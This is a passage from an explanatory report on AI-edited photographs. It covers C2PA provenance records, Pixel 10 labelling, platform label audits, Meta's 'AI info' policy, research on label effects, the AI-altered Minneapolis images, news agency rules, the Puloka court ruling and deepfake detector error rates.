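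The prompt is more informative because it is the closest the format comes to recording what the editor wanted. "Remove the tree" and "make her cry" describe very different edits even if the rest of the record is the same. A program can store the prompt in the manifest as an ingredient, along with reference pictures and settings such as the random seed. C2PA warns that prompts can contain personal information and that software should obtain the author's consent before including them, which people who intend to deceive will presumably not give.

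### The Pixel 10

Google's Pixel 10 phones, announced in August 2025, were the first Pixels with Content Credentials in the camera app. Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the app attaches a record to every JPEG photograph. According to IPTC, an ordinary shot has the source type computationalCapture. IPTC added this term to its vocabulary in September 2024 to distinguish AI edits that somebody requests from a modern phone's routine processing, which usually merges several exposures into one picture.

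The Google Photos app adds to a picture's record when the owner edits it. Google's help page lists the wording that users see. A photograph straight from the camera is labelled "Media captured with a camera". Removing an object with the Magic Eraser tool, which creates new pixels, adds "Edited with AI tools", while cropping or rotating adds "Edited with non-AI tools". If another company's app has recorded an edit without stating whether it used AI, the wording is "May have been edited by AI tools". These lines appear in the About panel of the mobile app but not in the web version.

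To explain why Google did not restrict the records to AI content, Lynch and Hanna cite research on the "implied truth effect", in which people who see labels on some AI content wrongly conclude that unlabelled content is free of AI. Google therefore wants to divide media into those with verifiable proof of how they were made and those without, so that a missing record means only that the origin is unknown.

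This solves one problem but puts genuine photographs from older phones in the same category as unmarked fakes, and people may come to distrust both. Google wanted to avoid marking only AI-edited pictures, but Google Photos does this with photographs that had no record to begin with. It adds a record if the owner uses Magic Eraser, but not if the owner crops the picture.

Signing every photograph also raises a privacy problem. If a phone used the same key each time, anyone could link a picture its owner posted anonymously to others posted under a real name. Lynch and Hanna report that the Pixel uses a new key and certificate for each image, and that Google's servers check that the phone and app are genuine without learning who the user is.

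### The 100x zoom

The Pixel 10 Pro and Pro XL can zoom to 100x. Google's older Super Res Zoom used tiny shifts between frames to recover detail that the camera had captured, according to Android Authority, a technology news site. The new Pro Res Zoom uses a diffusion model, the kind many image generators use. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* describes it as the first diffusion model to run in the Pixel camera app. According to Google's shop page, the phone uses generative AI to rebuild the distant image with new pixels.

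Some of the resulting detail is invented. Android Authority showed eight versions of the same person generated by one diffusion algorithm, with small random differences in the eyes, eyebrows, hairline and facial structure. Google seems to have been cautious about applying the model to people, but the same problem arises with a car's number plate, where the model could turn a blurred 3 into a sharp 8.

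*The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera* reports that the phone records these pictures as "edited with AI tools". The wording is slightly odd, because the photographer only pressed the shutter. A photograph from which Magic Eraser has removed a dust spot gets the same wording, so it isn't enough for someone deciding whether to trust the number plate.

### What a valid record cannot settle

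*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), an independent analysis of the standard, distinguishes a file's provenance, or history, from its authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents events. If somebody used a Pixel 10 to photograph an AI-generated picture on a large screen, the phone would accurately record that a camera captured the image.

The digital source type also doesn't show whether an edit alters the intent or meaning of content. The C2PA specification calls such an edit an "editorial transformation", a definition close to the EU's test for edits that need a mark. Its example of a change that doesn't qualify is re-encoding or scaling a file. Generative fill gets the value compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia whether it removes a speck from a wall or changes the expression on a face. Removing a protester by hand with the Clone Stamp gets the value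 humanEdits, as does removing a dust spot with the same tool.

Leaving the judgement to viewers is reasonable, but it works only if they can see the recorded edits in detail. A platform that reduces the record to a single phrase is applying a rule based on the tool used, as Instagram did with PetaPixel's photograph of a tower.

### What platforms keep and show

Most viewers never see the details in Content Credentials, because social platforms usually delete them. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with one video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The video's Content Credentials named OpenAI and recorded that generative AI had created it. Reporters posted the video on eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers anything, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description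 they had to click to open.

By September 2026 the situation had improved only partly. Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 realistic pictures and videos with ten AI tools, uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and then downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original marks were gone, except for signals that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could still read. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its own AI label to the downloaded file. So someone who saves a video from another platform and reposts it will often pass on a file without its history.

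A platform can read a record before deleting it, so an upload can lose its record and still be labelled. In the same test, the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, although 15 of the 17 files had carried a mark that the researchers could detect with free tools. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8.

Earlier audits by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, had found lower rates. In October 2025 five platforms labelled 169 of its 516 AI posts. In its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 AI images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Instagram's much better result in September is encouraging, but that test was small and used different AI tools, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

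IPTC traced many of the failures in March to differences in format. Meta's image generator wrote the digital source type into ordinary photo metadata, where Instagram looked for it. OpenAI and Google put the same term inside a C2PA manifest, which Instagram apparently did not check. LinkedIn checked the manifest but not the ordinary metadata, so it missed Meta's pictures. Pinterest checked both places but could interpret only OpenAI's simpler manifests, not Google's. IPTC recommends that AI tools write the term in both places.

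Differences between versions of the standard cause similar trouble. Google's help page lists support for versions 2.1 and 2.2, while the July paper, which describes the AI disclosure assertion, refers to version 2.4. The specification lets checking software ignore parts it doesn't support or treat the whole manifest as having unknown provenance.

All these tests used wholly generated material, which should be the easiest kind to label, so they don't show how platforms treat a photograph with one small edit. But a platform that deletes the record of a generated video will probably also delete the coordinates showing where a tree was removed from a photograph. It may also delete a Pixel owner's proof that a picture came from a camera and wasn't edited, which was the main benefit of giving every photograph a record.

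C2PA has a way to restore lost records. The signer keeps a copy of the record, called a manifest, in an online repository, and software finds it through an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint computed from the picture. This works only if the signer has stored a copy and the viewer's software searches for it.

### Test edits 1 to 4 in the record

Removing a dust spot with generative fill (edit 1) adds an "opened" action, an "edited" action and the value compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia to the record. If the software also records the region, a viewer can see that the edit covered perhaps 30 by 30 pixels of sky. Without the region, the record does not distinguish removing a dust spot from making a major change. Google Photos shows the edit as "Edited with AI tools".

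The record for a removed passer-by (edit 2) is almost the same as the one in C2PA's tree example. The region would be larger than for the dust spot, and the description could state that the user removed a person. The record would be the same whether the image ran in a travel brochure or in a report on a curfew, so an editor at the news site would still have to decide whether the man's absence mattered.

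Slimming a face or body (edit 3) may leave a weaker trace in the record than removing the dust spot. Traditional slimming tools push existing pixels inwards and don't generate new ones. A program that records such a tool as non-AI would put slimming a waist in the same category as cropping, even though slimming changes how a real person looks. If a generative model does the slimming, the record has the same source type as for the dust spot removal.

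Sharpening a blurred face (edit 4) fits the "enhanced" action. The source type would show that generative AI was used, and the region could mark the face. But "enhanced" suggests that the software brought out features the camera had captured, when the model may have made them up. A viewer could read all of a complete, correctly signed record and still believe that the sharpened face was the suspect's own.

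## Meta's "Made with AI" label and what people read into labels

Few people will ever open a photograph's signed provenance record. Most learn about an edit, if at all, from a short label the platform shows them. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has changed its label twice since May 2024. At first, Instagram put the same label on a photograph with one speck removed as on a picture generated from a prompt. Under the current rules, an ordinary photograph edited with AI has no visible label on the post.

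### How "Made with AI" became "AI info"

The label goes back to a dispute over a video made without AI. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden and his granddaughter exchanging "I Voted" stickers, looped in a way that suggested inappropriate behaviour. The case went to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the Board agreed that the clip could stay because Meta's policy on manipulated media covered only changes made with AI. In February 2024 the Board recommended that Meta label AI-altered media that could mislead people instead of removing it.

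In May 2024 Meta began putting "Made with AI" on posts when its systems found an industry-standard AI signal in the file or the uploader declared using AI. The Board had recommended something close to an audience-based rule, but Meta introduced a tool-based one, which is much easier to automate.

Photographers soon complained. Peter Yan's photograph of Mount Fuji got the label, and he asked the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, why, saying he had only used Photoshop to clean up some spots. PetaPixel found that Yan had removed a rubbish bin with a generative tool. This prompted its test with the speck on the Galata Tower, in which only Generative Fill triggered the label. The French skater Julien Cadot did not know why Instagram had labelled his video.

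In Fstoppers' *The ‘AI Info’ Controversy*, the photographer Michelle VanTine describes using Generative Fill to tidy a few stray hairs in a picture she took for a skincare company. For comparison, she made a similar picture from a typed prompt and a reference photo, and objected that both would get the same label. She did not mind the label for herself, but feared it would make her client's customers think the skin was fake. A colleague had begun avoiding any Photoshop tool that might trigger the label. VanTine also pointed out that a car rendered entirely with conventional 3D graphics software would have no label, while a photograph of a real car retouched with Photoshop's AI tools would.

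In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", conceding that the old label did not always match people's expectations. But Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reports that the menu behind the label stayed the same, with a general description of generative AI and no details of what AI had done to the picture. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) notes that the new name did not affect which pictures got the label either. Meta made a larger change that September, when it moved the label on AI-edited content into a menu and kept it visible only on AI-generated content.

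### What Meta labels now

Meta's help page on ordinary posts and its newer page on advertisements set out the current rules:

| Content | Label |
|---|---|
| Post with a signal that AI created it | "AI info" on the post |
| Post with a signal that AI modified it | Information in the post's options menu only |
| Post with realistic video or audio that someone created or altered digitally, with or without AI | The uploader may have to add "AI info" and may face a penalty for leaving it out |
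| Advertisement created or significantly edited with Meta's AI tools | "AI info" on the "About this ad" screen, sometimes also next to "Sponsored" |
| Advertisement created or edited with other companies' AI tools | The same |
| Advertisement with minor changes, such as resizing or colour correction | Usually none |

The rule for uploaders does not apply to images, so someone who narrates a reel with a realistic AI voice has to declare it, even if every word is true, but someone who posts an AI picture of a lawyer in tears does not. If the picture's file has lost its metadata, Meta's systems may have nothing to detect. People used to trusting photographs as evidence would probably expect the rule to be stricter for images.

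For images, the label therefore depends on whether the metadata indicates that AI created the picture or modified it. If Meta uses the digital source type to distinguish them, a photograph that was only enhanced with AI could still get the visible label if the editing program follows C2PA's inconsistent advice on AI enhancement.

Meta has used a different system for advertisements since 2024. Pavón (2025), in *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products*, explained that Meta would not label insignificant edits made with its own tools unless they added a photorealistic person. Significant edits got a label, either in the three-dot menu or next to the word "Sponsored", and an AI-generated photorealistic person always put the label next to "Sponsored". The rule about people is easy to automate, because software can recognise a human figure, but it is a rough guide to deception. A generated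 pedestrian behind a car would put the label next to "Sponsored", while a car that AI had made to look roomier could get the label in the menu.

On 1 June 2026 Meta began extending the system to advertisements made with other companies' tools and placing the information on the "About this ad" screen. Its help pages are inconsistent about the labelling. The newer one says the label "sometimes" also appears next to "Sponsored", without giving the conditions. A British version, apparently older, still says that ads showing photorealistic people get the prominent label and that ads made with other companies' tools are excluded.

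The newer page also refers to "significantly" edited images when the change was made with Meta's tools, but to "edited" images when it was made with another company's. Social Media Today reports that Meta detects outside tools through C2PA metadata. An advertiser who removes a speck in Photoshop may therefore get a label when an advertiser making the same edit with Meta's tool would not. A notice in a menu would not meet the EU's labelling duty for a deep fake. Pavón's update allows for regional differences where the law requires them.

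Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires political advertisers to declare certain content themselves, including realistic depictions of events that are not true recordings. Meta rejects an advertisement if it finds that the advertiser failed to disclose such content, and may penalise repeat offenders.

### The test edits on Instagram

On an ordinary post, removing a dust spot with generative fill (edit 1) and removing a passer-by (edit 2) both lead to a notice in the menu and no visible label. That is appropriate for the dust spot, but the notice is no more prominent when the passer-by is removed from a picture of a square in a post about a curfew, where the edit creates the emptiness the picture is meant to show.

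Meta treats slimming a body (edit 3) and sharpening a blurred face (edit 4) the same way in a photograph if the software records that it used AI. A traditional slimming tool may leave no signal. In a realistic video, however, the uploader may have to declare either edit, because the rule for video covers any digital alteration.

Noise reduction (edit 5) may also need a declaration, because removing the hiss from an interview is, read literally, a digital alteration, and the help page lists no exemption for small changes to realistic audio. Meta probably does not expect people to declare this, since all its audio examples are synthetic voices or conversations. The rule clearly covers a cloned word (edit 6). It does not require a declaration for either text edit, grammar correction (edit 7) or rewriting (edit 8).

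### Deepfakes without a label

Since the complaints of 2024, the most serious criticism of Meta has been that it labels too little. On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source posted an AI video of destroyed buildings in Haifa. The post received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but no one at Meta reviewed it. When the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta maintained that the video needed no label.

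The Oversight Board disagreed in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* (March 2026), concluding that Meta should have applied its "High Risk AI" label, which is for content that could deceive people on important matters. For video, even the ordinary label depended on the uploader disclosing the use of AI or on somebody referring the post to Meta's content policy team, and such referrals are rare. The Board recommended separate rules for AI content, better detection tools and much more frequent use of the high-risk label.

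A smaller case followed in September. A realistic video showed a Labour councillor in Scotland making a statement about refugees and rape that appears to be an AI fabrication. She reported it, but no human reviewer looked at it, and Meta later told the Oversight Board that it did not merit an AI label. The Board's decision, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech. Members disagreed about what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. Most favoured the "High Risk AI" label. One minority considered that too restrictive and preferred "AI info". Another minority would have removed the video, partly because Meta applies so few AI labels.

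EFCSN (2026), a European network of fact-checking organisations, made a similar complaint in a case about an AI video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar. It argued that Meta should add an informative label whenever content could reasonably mislead a significant part of the public. Meta reserves its stronger label for "particularly high risk" content.

Meta's software applies the "AI info" label with little effort, based on the tool used, while people occasionally apply the "High Risk AI" label, based on the likely effect on viewers. The Haifa video needed that human judgement within hours, but Meta reviewed it properly only after the Board intervened.

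### The argument for disclosing every use

Some photographers support the labels. Karl Taylor, a commercial photographer, told Fstoppers that "AI info" helps the public tell what is real. He compared it with French notices on retouched beauty advertisements, which were meant partly to protect young girls from impossible standards. A landscape photographer whom VanTine knows resented colleagues who add the northern lights with a few keystrokes while he travels to see them.

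Data Phoenix's *Meta is relocating the AI info label in AI-edited or modified images* makes the best argument against hiding the label. AI editing includes widening a picture's frame and inserting people who were never there, so putting the label for all of it in a menu may lead viewers to think a heavily manipulated picture is untouched. Disclosing every use of AI would also spare Meta from deciding which edits are minor.

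VanTine and Data Phoenix both object to labelling policies that blur the difference between minor retouching and fabrication. VanTine's concern is that a visible label on every edit makes a photo with tidied hair look fabricated, while Data Phoenix's is that a hidden notice lets a fabricated image pass as lightly retouched. Showing more detail, such as marking the edited region, as Content Credentials allow, would answer both objections, but only if people read it. If they see only a short phrase, much depends on how they interpret it.

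### Labels about process and labels about harm

Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish process labels, which describe how the content was made, from harm labels, which warn that it could mislead. "AI info" is a process label, while "High Risk AI" combines the two.

In the second experiment, in December 2023, 4,356 Americans each saw one real social media post with a misleading AI-generated image. Some saw no label. Others saw a notice that the image was "generated using artificial intelligence", that it was "edited or digitally altered", or that it "could mislead people". Two more groups saw the "could mislead people" warning combined with one of the other two notices. After an unrelated task, participants rated how far they believed the post's main claim.

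Every version of the label lowered belief. On average, mentioning AI lowered it by 0.18 standard deviations, mentioning alteration by 0.12 and warning that the image could mislead by 0.14. Combining the mention of AI with a warning had the largest effect, 0.34 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a change of that size moves the average viewer to about the 37th percentile of the unlabelled group, so many people still believed the claim.

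The milder label, "edited or digitally altered", lowered the credibility of the image itself about as much as "generated using artificial intelligence" did (0.24 and 0.23 of a standard deviation), which should worry photographers. Participants did rate the AI label as more helpful for understanding how the image was made. But all the images were wholly generated, so the experiment did not test how people would react to the same labels on a genuine photograph with a small edit.

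On average, participants also said that every label, including process labels such as "AI-generated", at least somewhat helped them judge whether the content was true, although a picture's origin does not establish this. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* reviews research in which people associated "AI manipulated" with the use of AI, but "manipulated" alone with bad intent.

The plain AI label did not measurably change people's stated willingness to share, like or comment on the post in either experiment. In the first, which 3,223 people completed or began, labels reading "Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False" all made people less willing to share. The AI label's weak effect is an advantage if a platform wants to inform people without suppressing legitimate posts, but the label is little help against a fake video of a bombed city.

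### True content with a label, false content without one

The photographers feared that viewers would doubt genuine pictures. The clearest evidence comes from text. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines and people's willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false". Participants took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had done all the work without human supervision, not that the headline was untrue.

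If a journalist uses a chatbot only to shorten a headline and the newspaper labels the article "AI-generated", readers will think no journalist worked on it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, reviewed the evidence and concluded that a generic label is not informative enough. It recommends labels that reflect the degree of AI involvement.

Labels on images have a similar effect. *That's another doom* tested accurate and inaccurate claims with human-made and AI-generated images, which Wittenberg and colleagues had not done, in a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Labels made people more sceptical of false claims illustrated with AI images, as intended. But they also made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled human-made ones. Some participants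 seem to have judged whether a claim was true by whether its image had a label, which would make a false caption on a genuine photograph more believable.

Wittenberg and colleagues call the suspected gain in credibility for unlabelled content "implied authenticity", though they note that Altay and Gilardi's results for headlines point the other way. The effect may be stronger for pictures, because people treat a photograph as evidence and a headline as a claim. Google gave every Pixel photograph a record partly to avoid implied authenticity. If the effect is real, Meta may have made edited photographs more credible by moving their notice into a menu.

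The Debrief reports that in a Journal of Science Communication study of more than 400 people, an AI label raised the credibility of false science posts and lowered trust in correct ones. Some readers may associate AI with technical expertise, at least on scientific subjects. The study is fairly small and contradicts the larger experiments on false content, so it's a poor basis for policy. But it suggests that the subject of a post affects how people read its label.

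Labels may also fail to make arguments less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read messages about public policies, such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and that the labels made no difference to this even though most participants believed them. A possible reason is that readers can assess an argument regardless of who wrote it, whereas a photograph's value as evidence depends on where it came from.

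People judge the person who discloses as well as the content. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use lowered trust in whoever disclosed it, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. That supports VanTine's worry about her client. In a study by Li and Lu, also in LeeYouk's review, people responded better to AI-generated news images when the organisation said it wanted to protect someone's privacy than when it cited costs or gave a bare disclaimer, though they still trusted it less than if it had used photographs.

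### The EU's icon tests

The European Commission had users in several member states test its icons for AI content before publishing them in June 2026. Versions with an explicit word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity, according to Freshfields, and PPC Land reports that adding such text to the basic icon improved its performance on every measure. Neither source gives the number of participants or the size of the difference. In *A label does not change behavior. The design of a label does*, behavioralinsight claims that the icon alone made almost no difference to how people perceived the content, but this is a commentator's second-hand account.

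The finding fits the complaints about "AI info", which leaves open whether AI wrote, drew, cleaned or merely resized something. The word "modified" at least implies that there was an original. However, people can notice a label, find it clear and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiment, people found "edited or digitally altered" understandable enough to act on, but they distrusted an image with that label about as much as one labelled as generated.

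The EU's Code of Practice nevertheless leaves the extra word optional, perhaps partly because of copyright. The law firm Bird & Bird, cited by PPC Land, argues that a compulsory choice between "generated" and "modified" could affect whether a work has copyright protection, since "generated" suggests it has no human author. Publishers would then have a financial reason to choose "modified", however the picture was made.

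Longer explanations are not necessarily better. PPC Land also mentions 2026 research in which disclosures that named the tool and described human oversight lowered readers' trust more than brief labels did. The source is a practitioner's guide, so the finding needs caution, but it weakens the case for platforms simply displaying more of the provenance record.

### From a survey to a feed

Most participants in these experiments had one post in front of them and knew that researchers would ask about it, yet some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said they had missed the label at first glance. In a feed, people scroll past hundreds of posts, and the notice for an edited photograph appears only if they open a menu.

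Meta's figures suggest that people rarely look beyond the "AI info" label. During 29 days in October 2024, the label appeared on Facebook screens more than 380 billion times, and users tapped it or took some other action on it more than 26 million times. On Instagram it appeared more than a trillion times and led to over 60 million actions. That is about one action for every 15,000 appearances on each platform. Meta counts a view whenever the label loads, whether or not anybody reads it. The low rate does not prove that the label had no effect, since people can read it without tapping it.

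The surveys also recorded what people said they would share, which may differ from what they do share. Wittenberg and colleagues collected their data in late 2023, when many participants knew little about generative AI, and warn that labels may have less effect as people see more of them. According to behavioralinsight, a 2026 longitudinal study found that the influence of AI labels on sharing had dropped significantly after 18 days.

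A single post also cannot show how labels on some posts affect trust in others. That effect probably depends on how many AI pictures a platform misses. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, only a third of the deep fakes on sensitive subjects had a platform label, so a user who assumes unlabelled pictures are genuine will often be wrong. That assumption would be sensible if platforms labelled nearly all AI pictures.

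None of the image experiments here compared small and large AI edits of the same genuine photograph, the comparison most relevant to Meta's menu. Meta is well placed to make it, since it could show the label on edited pictures to a random half of users and then compare what the two groups shared, reported and believed.

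## Photographs sharpened or altered with AI in news and in court

A platform can label an altered picture and let viewers decide what to make of it, but a picture editor or a judge has to decide whether to use the picture at all. In January 2026, a cable news channel and a US senator mistook AI-altered pictures from Minneapolis for unaltered ones. Some of these pictures may well have come from people who only wanted a clearer view of a real event.

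### Where the extra detail comes from

Suppose a security camera records a distant face in black and white, 6 pixels wide and 8 pixels high. The image has 48 brightness values, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Each value is an average of the light that fell on one part of the sensor. One pixel covers the whole left eye and has the value 90.

An editor enlarges the face eight times in each direction, to 48 by 64 pixels. The new picture has 3,072 values, but the camera recorded only 48. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, copies each recorded value into a block of 64 pixels. The face looks like a mosaic, which shows how little the camera recorded. Other traditional methods blend neighbouring values into a smooth blur. Ordinary sharpening exaggerates existing differences, so if the pixel with the value 90 sits beside one with 130, they might become 80 and 140. This makes the edge look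 crisper but doesn't add details such as eyelashes.

A generative model fills the block with a detailed eye because faces in its training data have eyes in that position. But many different eyes fit the value 90. Sixteen dark pixels at 30 and 48 lighter ones at 110 could depict an open eye, while eight pixels at 20 and 56 at 100 could depict a closed one, and both sets average exactly 90. The model produces one version with no sign that others were possible. Comparing it with the blurred original doesn't show whether the eye was open, since both versions match the original value.

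The detail that cameras now invent with AI hardly matters in a landscape. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) describes most of it as harmless because it amounts to crisper edges and textures. But the risk grows with the zoom, and AI enlargement sometimes changes a face subtly or even makes it look like someone else's. When the model runs inside the camera, the photographer may have no unprocessed version for comparison, although Google's Pixel phones do record that AI was involved. The paper proposes a method for recovering the picture as it was before the generative step.

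### Minneapolis, January 2026

On 7 January an agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good. He wore a mask in eyewitness videos. Users of X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to "unmask" him, and the resulting face spread within hours, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). PolitiFact rated claims that the pictures showed the real agent "Pants on Fire", its lowest rating. Sharpening starts from a blurred image of the face, but here the mask hid part of the face completely. Some users may have believed that the software could reveal the face under the mask, but the result could still have led people to an innocent man who resembled it.

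On 22 January, the White House posted an altered photograph that showed Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the unaltered photograph about 30 minutes earlier, and in it Levy Armstrong's expression is neutral, according to CBS News. Many X users said the White House version looked manipulated. Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered version. It had no watermark or other visible sign of editing, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*. The White House answered questions with a link to its spokesman's post about memes, so it remains unclear who made the edit and with which tool.

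Noem's post was much more useful than Google's checking tool, which gave inconsistent results, including one that the picture was authentic. A Google spokesperson told The Intercept that the company was trying to understand the discrepancy.

On 24 January immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. Someone used AI to enhance a frame from a bystander's video of the shooting. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, describes the original frame as extremely blurry and the errors AI added as crisp. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) points out that in the enhanced version an agent has no head or hands, and a leg merges with a gun on the ground. The picture spread on Instagram, Facebook, X and Threads. Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor while condemning the killing, according to The Peninsula's *'Misrepresent reality':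 AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026).

Because the agent's head was missing, anyone who looked closely could see that something was wrong with the picture. If the model had given the agent a plausible face, the picture would have been harder to expose and more dangerous to anyone the face resembled.

The cable channel MS NOW aired an AI-enhanced version of Pretti's official portrait that made his shoulders look broader. The channel said it had taken the picture from the internet without realising it had been edited, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026). Critics, including the podcaster Joe Rogan, accused the channel of making Pretti more handsome. PolitiFact also investigated a picture on X that seemed to show Pretti holding a gun and found it was not a real photo. Fortune (2026) reports that people across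 the political spectrum shared AI-edited pictures after the two shootings.

The crying picture and the enhanced frame are false in different ways. Whoever altered Levy Armstrong's face replaced a clearly recorded expression with another when the true version was already public, so the edit can't have been meant to make the image clearer. The frame of the shooting contained so little detail that its editor may have believed the software was recovering what the camera had recorded. Durbin and MS NOW altered nothing themselves, so a rule against intentional deception would probably clear both of them, but their audiences would still be left with a false picture. Even an enhancement made in good faith can damage the evidence, since a frame with a headless agent gives sceptics a reason to dismiss the genuine video it came from.

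### What news agencies allow

News agencies supply pictures to thousands of outlets that cannot check each one, and their retouching rules are older than generative AI. The Associated Press forbids adding any element to a photograph or removing one from it. Its staff may crop and make modest adjustments to tone and colour, but may use a cloning tool only to remove sensor dust or scratches on scanned film. AP's 2023 guidance applies the same ban to generative AI. An AI-made picture can run if it is the subject of the story and the caption makes its origin clear, much as NPR published Grok's invented face beside the real image. Reuters has similar rules, and also forbids sharpening only a selected part of a picture.

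News agencies enforce their editing rules even when the change seems trivial. In March 2024, AP, Reuters and others withdrew a family photograph of the Princess of Wales and her children after noticing signs of editing, including around a child's sleeve. They did not need to establish whether the editor had used AI or changed what the picture showed.

The agencies' rule differs somewhat from all four tests in the labelling laws. It covers any change to the contents of the frame, whatever the tool, size or effect. An editor on deadline therefore doesn't have to decide whether removing a passer-by matters, but the rule also excludes many harmless pictures. It would be too strict for the general public, but an agency can ask its photographer for the original file.

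The wording covers generative sharpening less clearly, because sharpening adds no distinct object. The sensible reading is that invented eyes are an added element, even though the face already had eyes. Generative zoom on a phone is even harder to police, because the phone invents detail before the photographer has a file to edit.

### The enhanced video in Washington v. Puloka

Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges over a shooting at a bar near Seattle in 2021. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of it on a phone, and the original video was already in evidence. Puloka's lawyers also wanted to show the jury a version enhanced with software from Topaz Labs. Their expert argued that the original had low resolution, motion blur and "blocky" edges, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Gizmodo reports that the expert's background was in creative video production and that he had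 never worked on a criminal case.

ZDNET's *a US judge bars using AI-enhanced video in a murder trial* reports that the enhanced video had 16 times as many pixels as the original. If the software quadrupled the width and height, it had to calculate about 15 of every 16 pixels. Prosecutors called the enhanced video "inaccurate, misleading, and unreliable".

The judge excluded the AI-enhanced video on 29 March 2024. Washington's courts use the Frye test, which admits a new scientific method only if the relevant experts generally accept it. Film-makers use Topaz's software widely, but Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that the judge considered forensic video analysts the relevant experts, and they had not accepted it. The choice of experts mattered because film-makers want a picture that looks good, whereas an analyst has to be able to say which pixels the camera recorded.

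An expert on forensic video testified that nearest neighbour is the most accurate way to enlarge small objects, citing a working group that writes guidance on digital evidence. According to CaseBriefsCo's summary, the court also found that neither the defence's expert nor forensic analysts nor the court itself could evaluate what Topaz's software had done. The judge worried that the jury would hear a second trial about a process that nobody could peer-review.

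It was therefore enough for the judge that nobody could check for errors, and he or she did not need to find a specific one like the headless agent. A software company could partly answer this objection by blurring clear videos, running its model on them and publishing how often the restored details were wrong. The difficulty with the eye would remain, because an error rate over thousands of faces doesn't show which version is right for this one.

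The jury lost little, since it still had the original video. The decision comes from a single trial court and does not bind others.

### What US evidence rules have done since

Federal courts have no rule specifically for AI-enhanced pictures. The closest attempt is proposed Rule 707, whose text appears in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the reliability standard for experts if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. Even in federal court, the proposal wouldn't have changed much for a defendant like Puloka, who had an expert.

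The committee that oversees federal court rules published the proposal for comment in August 2025. It drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The American Association for Justice considered it too broad, and the American Bar Association considered it redundant. In June 2026 the overseeing committee sent it back for more study, according to the law firm Proskauer. A small conference is planned for the autumn, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version could take effect for more than three years.

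The same advisory committee has been working separately on a possible amendment about deepfakes. For now, federal judges apply the general rules. A party must offer enough evidence that a picture is what the party claims it is, and an expert who enhanced it must have used a reliable method. These rules can probably deal with a case like Puloka's, where everyone knew about the enhancement. It is harder to deal with a picture that nobody recognises as enhanced, like the portrait on MS NOW.

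### Detectors on retouched photographs

An editor who doesn't have the original photograph might use a detector. In *Deceptive Beauty*, Concas, La Cava and colleagues (2025) trained two older neural networks, AlexNet and VGG19, to recognise face swaps in celebrity videos, then tested them on pictures with smoothed skin. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested another network, ResNet50, with four kinds of retouching. The table shows the share of real faces that each network wrongly classified as fake.

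| Network | Retouching | Untouched faces | Retouched faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Strongest skin smoothing | 22.4% | 57.0% |
| VGG19 | Strongest skin smoothing | 30.2% | 25.0% |
| ResNet50 | Slight skin smoothing | 27.1% | 27.6% |
| ResNet50 | Heavy skin smoothing | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| ResNet50 | Heavy brightening | 27.1% | 28.6% |
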